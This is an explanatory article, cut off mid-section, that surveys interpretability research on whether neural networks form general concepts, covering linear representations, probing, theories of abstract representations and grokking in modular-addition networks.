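# Do neural networks form general concepts? What interpretability research has found

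## What it would mean for a network to have a general concept

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Such models answer questions, translate and write software, but their weights aren't labeled with what they do, and a good answer does not show how the network produced it.

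Interpretability research examines the inside of trained networks, and one of its central questions is whether they form general concepts. A model may produce "cold" after "the opposite of hot is" because that string was common in its training data, or because it has an internal state that represents oppositeness, which it also uses for "big", for French words and for pairs absent from the training data. The difference matters in practice because a network that relies on memorised strings will fail on inputs those strings don't cover.

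In cognitive science, according to Shani (2026) in *From Found to Designed*, a concept is a mental representation that lets people categorise objects, events and ideas, supports generalisation and communication, and remains stable across encounters and individuals. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a less demanding notion, on which having a concept consists in having certain abilities and does not require consciousness. Räz also separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferential links such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs. A workable definition for research on networks, close to Räz's, is that a concept is an internal representation that stands for a property, relation or kind of thing across many surface forms. A surface form is the particular wording, language,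 format or set of pixels in which a content appears.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Take the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each, that is, a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This starting vector contains general information about the token without regard to its neighbours. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. In the notation of Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the vector h after layer ℓ is

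h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + Σ a(ℓ, j)

where a(ℓ, j) is the output of attention head number j in that layer and MLP(ℓ) is the output of the layer's feed-forward part. The list of numbers that a layer or component produces for a given input is its activation.

Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with a key gives that key's position a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the stream at "bank", which can pick up "water" and "mud" from earlier in a sentence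 and come to represent a riverbank. In the prompt about opposites, the network makes its prediction at the last position, after "clean →", so attention heads have to carry whatever it extracts from "hot → cold" to that position.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the usual formula, act(h W₁) W₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector h, typically to four times its length. A simple non-linear function, act, then suppresses some of the resulting numbers, and W₂ brings the vector back to its original length. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these layers combine what the attention heads have gathered and add associated knowledge from the weights. For example, once "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are in the same stream, a feed-forward layer can add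 "in San Francisco". After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, ideally with "dirty" as the most probable token.

### Concepts as directions

Nothing in this arithmetic is labeled "opposite". If the network has the concept, it must be somewhere in the activations. The most common idea about where is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a line through that space, and the further along it an activation lies, the more of the property it indicates, or the stronger the evidence for it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman".

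Directions are appealing partly because they can be added, so one activation can lie far along "tall", "symmetric" and "peak" at the same time. If directions may overlap a little, a network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when each feature must remain linearly readable.

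Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. One claim concerns a displacement, a vector v that separates matched pairs of activations, so that h(x′) − h(x) ≈ v for every pair. Another concerns a readout, a list of weights w for which w · h + b is high when the concept is present. The two lists have the same length, but they change differently when coordinates are rescaled. If every value of one coordinate is doubled, the matching entry of v doubles, while the matching entry of w must halve to give the same reading. So the direction that best reveals a concept need not be the direction in which to push activations to change it.

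The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data. The feature is then linearly represented at that place if some linear formula W h + b predicts it on those data with an average error below a stated tolerance.

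Failing to find a direction for a concept in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When researchers trained linear classifiers to read from its activations whether a disc was white or black, accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", it rose to 99 per cent. The activations already contained the information, but the first labels didn't match how the network encoded it. Some relations also lack a linear form even though the model has learned them. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, a linear formula leads from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, although the model has learned both. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear formulas tend to work for pairs that often occur together in the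 training data, but whether frequency is the cause remains open.

### One relation in three formats

The relation "opposite of" illustrates the difference between a surface pattern and a concept. Opiełka and colleagues presented it to language models in three formats. The first is an English list that pairs each word with its antonym, such as "resistant" with "susceptible", and ends with "hairy", for which the model must supply the antonym. The second is a French version of the list. The third is multiple choice, where a word such as "unveil" comes with four options and the correct response is the letter in front of "conceal".

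A program that only counts which words tend to occur together could do fairly well on the English list, since "hot" and "cold" often appear near each other. It would need separate entries for the French pairs, and nothing in its tables would connect the two sets. The multiple-choice question would require another skill, because the answer is a letter that depends on the order of the options. A network with a general concept of opposites would contain some state that is the same in all three cases, while other parts of the network handle language and layout. Opiełka and colleagues define abstraction this way, as encoding the relation while discarding details such as "English" or "multiple-choice".

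Abstraction comes in degrees, from a memorised string to a fully general concept. A representation of "antonym in a multiple-choice question", for example, would cover thousands of word pairs but only in one layout. A finding that a model "has the concept" should therefore include the range of surface forms over which it holds.

### Five tests

Researchers who report that a network has a concept may have shown quite different things. Five properties are worth keeping apart:

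- Readability: a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from the activations alone whether the concept is present, for instance whether a prompt concerns antonyms or synonyms.
- Invariance: the representation stays the same when the surface form changes and the content does not.
- Extension: it works for new cases, such as word pairs unlike those used to train the network or to fit the probe.
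- Use: the network relies on it, so that changing the representation changes the output in the expected way.
- Reuse: the same representation contributes to different tasks, say to naming an antonym and to spotting a contradiction.

Readability and use are the easiest to confuse. Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation is formed (the step from input to activation) from how it is used (the step from activation to output). A probe gives evidence only about formation, and it may detect a by-product that no later layer uses. To establish use, researchers have to intervene. One common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Opiełka and colleagues break the antonym relation in a prompt by writing "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then insert a single attention head's average activation on intact prompts. If the probability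 of "dirty" goes up, that head carries information that affects the answer.

Even when a probe succeeds, it is unclear which concept it has found. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the examples used to train a probe for "politician" are also examples of "person" and of "political", so researchers must choose contrasting examples carefully. Räz describes the same difficulty for image classifiers, which may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. Shani says the field still lacks criteria for distinguishing concepts that a model encodes from features that merely correlate with the probe.

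A representation can affect a network's answers without staying the same across prompt formats, and the reverse is also possible. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), adding a vector taken from prompts that listed antonyms to the activations of GPT-J made the model continue the words 'The word "limitless", means' with "finite". The vector therefore affects behaviour outside the lists it came from. But Opiełka and colleagues compared the attention heads with the strongest effect on answers to the heads whose activations were most alike across formats, and found no overlap between the top five of each kind in any of four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

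A regularity can also hold for the cases where researchers first noticed it but break down on others. Adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell below 30 per cent on a larger benchmark with more kinds of relation. A study confined to the early test would have missed this failure to extend to other relations.

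Reuse is the most demanding property, because a mechanism can handle every new case of one task and play no part in any other. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a clear instance in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a component that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same component is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in a bibliography, where the model has not been told to add anything, but the year of publication is the sum of the journal's volume number, 36, and the year before its founding, 1959. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This experiment supports both use and reuse.

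### Relations, variables and categories of categories

Interpretability researchers use the word "concept" broadly. Feldhus and Kopf include anything from "words starting with 'anti-'" to legal terminology and the names of capital cities. Higher-order concepts are a narrower category. A concept is higher-order when its content is about other content, so that no list of words or shapes in the input could define it.

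Relations are the clearest case of a general concept. "Hot → cold" and "big → small" are both pairs of opposites, though "hot" and "big" need not share any property. A detector for particular words will not find the relation between the words in each pair.

A variable is a slot in a computation that can hold different values and that the network handles in the same way whatever the value. A small mechanism called the induction head comes close to using one. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and, some lines later, "Michael" again. At "Jordan", an early attention head records in the stream that "Michael" came just before. At the second "Michael", a later head finds that record and copies "Jordan" forward as the likely next token. The same two heads complete "Marie Curie" and continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised. Beckmann and Queloz call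 the procedure content-agnostic, but they do not yet count it as grasping a principle.

Finally, a category may consist of other categories. The usual account of image classifiers, which Räz examines, is that early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer combines those into cats and dogs. For language models, a further question is whether they represent "mammal" as a kind of "animal". Park and colleagues found that the step from the vector for "animal" to the vector for "mammal" is almost perpendicular to the "animal" vector itself, as if the step added detail without changing the amount of "animal". Lee and colleagues report the objection that even random directions are almost perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The angle is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy on its own.

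### The dispute over symbols and form

Long before transformers existed, researchers disputed whether networks could have abstractions of this kind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) observed that thought is systematic, meaning, for example, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a system of symbols explains this because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, whereas a network that merely associates patterns could acquire one thought without the other. If a network did turn out to be systematic, they argued, it would be because it implemented a symbol system, and the symbols would still explain the systematicity.

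In *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus (2001) emphasized variables, which let a rule such as "the output equals the input" hold for any value. He considered simple networks trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples. These networks failed on odd numbers because the output unit for the last digit had never had to produce a 1. People extend the rule to odd numbers at once. Marcus concluded that the mind must contain operations over variables, which the popular network designs of the time did not provide. His argument did not rule out other designs.

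*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the activations of many models closely, though only approximately, fit a known scheme for storing symbols in vectors. This scheme, the tensor product representation, multiplies the vector for each slot by the vector for its content and adds up the results. On this reading, symbols belong in the description of a network, but the network only approximates the exact symbol processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn would have required.

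*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known sceptical position on language models. It describes a language model as a system that strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this account, readers supply the meaning. Measuring activations cannot settle the part of this claim that concerns what meaning is, because a representation of "antonym" shared across languages might still lack meaning in the sense of a speaker's intention to communicate. But experiments can address the suggestion, which others have drawn from the paper, that nothing inside the model goes beyond the statistics of word sequences.

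Beckmann and Queloz reject that suggestion and propose three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when an internal feature unifies the many ways a thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding links such features into facts and tracks changes, as OthelloGPT does with the board. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that replaces a store of separate cases. They find evidence for all three, but they do not conclude that language models understand as people do. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised passages, crude shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel and jointly determine the output. A model can therefore contain a general procedure and still give an answer that the procedure would not have produced. In studies of syllogisms, for example, researchers found a mechanism that handles logical form correctly,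 yet models accept a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one about apples and institutions, because mechanisms that respond to content outweigh the formal one.

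## Theory: when training should produce abstract representations

If a trained network can hold both general procedures and crude shortcuts, it matters when training produces each. For networks much simpler than a language model, researchers can work out part of the answer mathematically, provided they have a computable definition of "abstract". Most use a definition from neuroscience.

### Decoding under new conditions

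Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials the correct responses and the rewards changed without warning, and nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or context, was in force. Researchers usually check whether neurons encode the context by fitting a linear decoder on some trials of every kind and testing it on other trials of the same kinds. Bernardi and colleagues added a stricter test, in which they fitted the decoder under only some conditions, such as rewarded trials, and tested it under others, such as unrewarded trials. They call the decoder's accuracy on this test cross-condition generalisation performance, and they count a variable as abstract if this accuracy is clearly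 higher than randomly placed points would give.

Suppose a network turns images of digits into three numbers, and the digits vary in parity and size. Here are two ways in which it could arrange them:

| Digit | First geometry | Second geometry |
|---|---|---|
| even, small | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| odd, small | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| even, large | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| odd, large | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |

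In both geometries, the third number is 0.5 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, so a decoder fitted on all four kinds can separate odd from even perfectly. A simple decoder fitted on small digits alone takes the difference between their odd and even averages, (1, 0, 0.5), and computes each point's dot product with it. Small even digits score 0 and small odd digits score 1.25, so the threshold is halfway between, at 0.625. In the first geometry, large even and odd digits also score 0 and 1.25, so the decoder classifies them all correctly. In the second, large even digits score 1 and large odd digits score 0.25, so it misclassifies them all.

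The reason is the angle between the step from even to odd for small digits and the same step for large digits. In the first geometry the two steps are identical, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. In the second geometry the cosine is −0.6. Researchers call the average of such cosines the parallelism score.

Reversed directions also occur in brains. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained on neural activity to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. When tested on the positions of prey, it was 73 per cent accurate for the prey the person was chasing but 32 per cent accurate for the prey they had not chosen, well below chance (50 per cent). In the monkeys, ordinary decoding of context was about 90 per cent accurate in one prefrontal region just after an image appeared, but cross-condition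 accuracy was at chance. The same region had held the context in an abstract format before the image appeared.

It is less clear whether the format matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition accuracy for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by an estimated 5 to 7 points, but the margins of error were much wider and Bernardi and colleagues found that this fall was not significant. The data therefore don't establish that the format predicts errors better than the mere presence of the information does.

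The same researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, most of them meaningless. A linear probe could read nearly all 35 groupings from the second hidden layer with almost perfect accuracy, but only parity and size passed the cross-condition test. So in a layer like this, a successful probe is almost no evidence that the network has formed the concept.

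### The theorem on global minima

A simulation like this does not show whether the result was luck. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025, revised March 2026) proved in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* that every optimal network has this geometry for one class of tasks.

Their network has a single hidden layer of units with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each input x comes with d labels, each +1 or −1 (for the digits, d = 2), and the network f has to output all of them. Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights:

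Σ ‖y − f(x)‖² + λ₁(‖W₁‖² + ‖b‖²) + λ₂‖W₂‖²

Here W₁ and b are the weights and offsets leading into the hidden layer, and W₂ the weights leading out of it. The theorem requires that every combination of labels occur equally often and that there be at least 2d hidden units. The inputs may be "whitened", meaning that all input vectors are perpendicular to one another, so similarities between images give no information about which digits share a parity. The inputs may also resemble one another in ways that already align with the labels.

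Under these conditions, at every global minimum (every setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss), the hidden activations r of two inputs i and j satisfy

rᵢ · rⱼ = c(d + yᵢ · yⱼ)

for some positive constant c. The right-hand side is proportional to the number of labels that the two inputs share. For digits it is 4c if they agree in parity and size, 2c if they agree in one and 0 if they agree in neither. These values put the four kinds of digit at the corners of a square, and the parallelism score is exactly 1.

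The proof describes each hidden unit by its activation pattern, the list of numbers that enter its ReLU across the training examples, instead of by its weights. Once these patterns are fixed, formulas give the best outgoing weights and the smallest incoming weights, so the loss depends on the patterns alone. The order of the units doesn't matter, so the network can be described by how much of each pattern it contains. Allowing fractional amounts makes the loss convex, which means any local minimum is a global minimum. A mixture of patterns is then optimal if adding a little of any other pattern would not lower the loss. Wang and colleagues solved this condition and found that the optimal mixture contains only units that each respond to one value of one label. For the digits, these are "odd", "even", "small" and "large" units. Since there are only 2d kinds of unit, an ordinary finite network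 can reach the optimum.

The weight penalty is essential because without it, a wide network could fit the labels just as well from a nearly random hidden layer. A single "odd" unit used for both small and large digits incurs a smaller penalty than a separate unit for each.

The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions under which language models are trained. It assumes that the training labels are the concepts themselves, but nobody gives a language model a label for "opposite". It also assumes that every combination of labels occurs in training, so it applies to a new decoder fitted on small digits, but not to a network that has never trained on large odd digits. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues proved only that the abstract solution is a strict local minimum, which means that no small change to the weights improves on it. A better solution of another kind could exist. The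 proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the abstract solution, although gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights step by step in whichever direction reduces the loss, did reach it in the simulations.

### How directions align during training

In practice, alignment is often imperfect. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained an image network on coloured shapes and measured the cosine between the shape direction for red objects and the one for blue objects. It rose, then fell and settled well below 1. To explain such curves, they exactly solved the simpler case of a linear network with two binary concepts (shape and colour), symmetrical data, and outgoing weights that are optimal at every moment of training.

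They split the average activations of the four classes into a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour and a part that depends on the combination. The combination part separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. If ν is the strength of the combination part divided by the strength of the shape part, the alignment α of the shape direction is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

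The formula also fits the digits. For parity in the second geometry, ν is 4, and α comes out at −0.6. Raw inputs and training targets have such ratios too, νₓ and νᵧ, and these alone determine where a network with one hidden layer ends up:

α∞ = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

Separate labels for shape and colour contain no combination part, so νᵧ is 0 and α∞ is 1, in agreement with the earlier theorem. In next-token prediction, the target is one of many tokens that could have followed, and Yang and colleagues note that νᵧ may then be too large to ignore. If the theory carries over to language models, we should expect them to show partial alignment.

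Adding hidden layers increases the final alignment when the targets are more aligned than the inputs. With whitened inputs (νₓ = 1, alignment 0) and targets with an alignment of 0.8, the equations give a final alignment of 0.5 for one hidden layer and about 0.72 for five.

How alignment changes during training depends on the initial weights. Each part of the representation grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. The shape part usually grows faster, so alignment overshoots its final value, then declines as the combination part catches up. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. A network may therefore be more abstract halfway through training than at the end. Two of the theory's predictions held in small convolutional networks with ReLU units, tested over 20 runs per setting. Deeper networks ended up more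 aligned, and larger initial weights lowered the peak.

The one change ReLU makes to the theory is that the inputs matter more. In very wide ReLU networks, perfect labels lead to perfect alignment only if νₓ is at most 1. Above 1, alignment drops, and in the extreme it approaches −1. Whitened inputs have a νₓ of exactly 1, which is also where the guarantee of Wang and colleagues ends.

People who use probes need to know the error after transfer. Yang and colleagues approximate the error of a shape probe fitted on red objects and tested on blue ones as Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u‖ is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, and σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe. If the distance is four times the spread, the error is about 2 per cent at α = 1, 16 per cent at α = 0.5 and 50 per cent at α = 0. The same formula applies to a truth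 probe tested on a new kind of statement.

They also proved, for very wide networks with two common types of non-linear function, that passing activations through the function never strengthens alignment and generally weakens it. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, Google's small open language model, they switched off the non-linear function in one feed-forward layer just before measuring. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from English to Spanish. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The experiment supports the result about non-linear functions, but the model was already fully trained, so the account of training remains untested in language models.

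### The same picture from two different networks

These theories concern networks whose targets single out the relevant variables. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that conventional training finds such variables when the targets don't single them out. They suspect that it tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A concept is fractured if the network handles it with several disconnected mechanisms, one for each context, when a single mechanism would be enough. It is entangled if changing it also changes things that should be independent of it, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation.

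Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked the most interesting as parents and received their offspring. A small network produced each image by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. Because the network has so few inputs, researchers can draw every neuron's response as a picture and see the whole network at once.

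One lineage led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that produced it into a standard layered network, then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent until its image looked the same. The two networks differed internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patchwork. Changing single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the face incoherently. The published examples are a selection, but the full set of weight changes is public. Changes along random directions in weight space gave the same contrast, so it is unlikely that the trained network has the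 same structure in different coordinates.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they resembled a face, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained the network to match the skull's pixels from the start.

These findings are consistent with the theorem on global minima, because the skull network had no label for symmetry and its loss depended only on the colours. The comparison shows that perfect output does not imply a shared internal concept.

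### From one skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis, but there is considerable reason to doubt it. The most important difference is in the training data. A network trained to draw a single skull has only one symmetrical object to reproduce, so it gains little from representing symmetry as such. A language model's training data contain addition in countless settings, and using one shared procedure for all of them could save a great deal of capacity. Kumar and colleagues concede that training on many skulls might produce a similarly unified representation, though they didn't run that experiment. Work on small networks with more varied training data is relevant here.

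Fracture also depends partly on the network's architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find well-structured solutions for these image networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. Open-ended breeding does not always prevent fracture either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that can interpret images. The skull network it examined changed more smoothly than the one trained by gradient descent, but none of its weights neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

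The evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 (2020) added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025 GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with words in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues read this as two separate procedures for one task. It could equally be a single procedure competing with the model's tendency to write grammatical sentences, since replacing "I" with "you" makes the next word, "am", wrong. Kumar and colleagues also argue that correct answers from later models don't prove that their representations are unified, because the imposter skull is perfect too. That is fair, but it means that correct answers can never count against the hypothesis, and only examining the model's internals can settle it.

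The evidence from inside models is mixed. Studies of OthelloGPT found many narrow rules tied to particular squares where a person would use one general rule. But Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses the same addition component in unrelated kinds of text, which a thoroughly fractured model would not do.

Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations when an added penalty encourages them. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the skull study, added a second network to compress the main network's activations and penalised the main network when the compression failed. An image network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular neurons. The researchers also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. With the penalty, the median transformer needed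 about a twelfth as many steps to solve problems it had not trained on. With only the usual pressure towards small weights, the median transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but failed almost all new problems for tens of thousands more. It solved them at around 79,000 steps, after regular patterns had gradually formed in its activations.

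## Small networks trained from scratch

Researchers studying when general concepts form also train small networks on artificial tasks, because a language model's training data are too large and varied for anyone to say exactly which abstractions would fit them, and retraining the model to test one change is expensive. In an artificial task, researchers write the rule that generates the examples, so they know what a general solution looks like. They can change the number or variety of examples and retrain, and repeat each run from different random weights to see whether a result was due to chance.

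### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with 113 in place of 12. Each prompt contained two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the correct output was the remainder of their sum. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary token with a random starting vector, so at first 5 was no closer to 6 than to 90.

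Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned each number into an angle rather than storing the training pairs in a lookup table, which would not have helped with the other 70 per cent. Let P be the modulus (12 or 113), k a whole number and w = 2πk/P. The number n corresponds to the angle wn, and the network represents it by the point (cos wn, sin wn) on a circle. With P = 12 and k = 1, this is a clock face. Adding angles performs modular addition because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

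The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to get the coordinates of a + b from those of a and b. Two identities from trigonometry do this:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Attention can help with the multiplications, because a head multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

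cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so this step is only a weighted sum. If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, which is higher than the score of any other candidate.

The sum 10 + 3 can be worked out on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Candidate 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. A second circle with steps of 150 degrees (k = 5) widens the gap, because the right answer still scores 1 there but its neighbours score −0.87.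 Over both circles, the right answer totals 2, its neighbours total 0 and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

The trained network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A sum of five cosine waves explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers deleted any of the five frequencies from those scores, the loss rose markedly. When they deleted everything else, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was noise. They also removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines from the feed-forward layer's activations, and the network then did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. The circles can therefore be read from the activations, the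 network uses them, and they also work for thousands of pairs that were absent from training.

### The jump from memorising to the rule

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon got all its training pairs right but failed on most others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delay researchers call grokking. The transformers that learned division modulo 97 without the added penalty also showed this delay.

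Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network fitted the training pairs without using the circles. The general mechanism then grew until about pass 9,400, as the network relied more and more on the circles for those pairs. Accuracy did not reveal this change, because it stayed perfect on the training pairs while the network still failed on new ones. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after the memorised pairs faded, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

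The likely cause of the change is weight decay, the pressure towards small weights that the theorem on global minima also relies on. Once the network gets every training pair right, it can still reduce its weights by replacing many stored pairs with one mechanism. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks never grokked. With enough training pairs, performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together, without a delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes which circles a network ends up with to a lottery among frequencies, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

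### A different algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They call the method described above the Clock. The other method appeared in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to give any two numbers equal weight. Such a network also places its numbers on circles, but its attention can only add the two points, which amounts to finding their midpoint.

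On the clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3 and of 0 and 1 both lie at an angle of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Each pair's sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, and all pairs with that remainder have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to it fill two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the method the Pizza. The network finds the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle, which turns both 15 and 195 degrees into 30 degrees, the position of 1. It can do this without multiplying the inputs because, for an angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

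The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The score of the right answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on the distance between the inputs in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network was right 33 per cent of the time with only one circle and 91 per cent with three, since pairs that fail on one circle can succeed on another.

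Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and normal attention in varying proportions to see what determines whether a network learns the Pizza or the Clock. Networks with little normal attention learned the Pizza, and those with more learned the Clock. The transition was sharp, and wider networks needed a higher proportion of normal attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest may have been close, since the criterion for a clean circle was strict. Others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain.

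So even when a network has found a general rule for a simple task, its perfect answers do not show which rule it found. Later work suggests that the algorithms are less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract description covers them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that the output scores of such networks tend to have a common shape, and traces the differences in earlier layers to how the waves for the two inputs line up. If so, whether two networks count as sharing a concept depends on how detailed the description is.

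### Roles that any token can fill

The circles suit one operation on numbers, but Marcus was concerned more broadly with variables that can hold any value. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what makes a network develop such variables.

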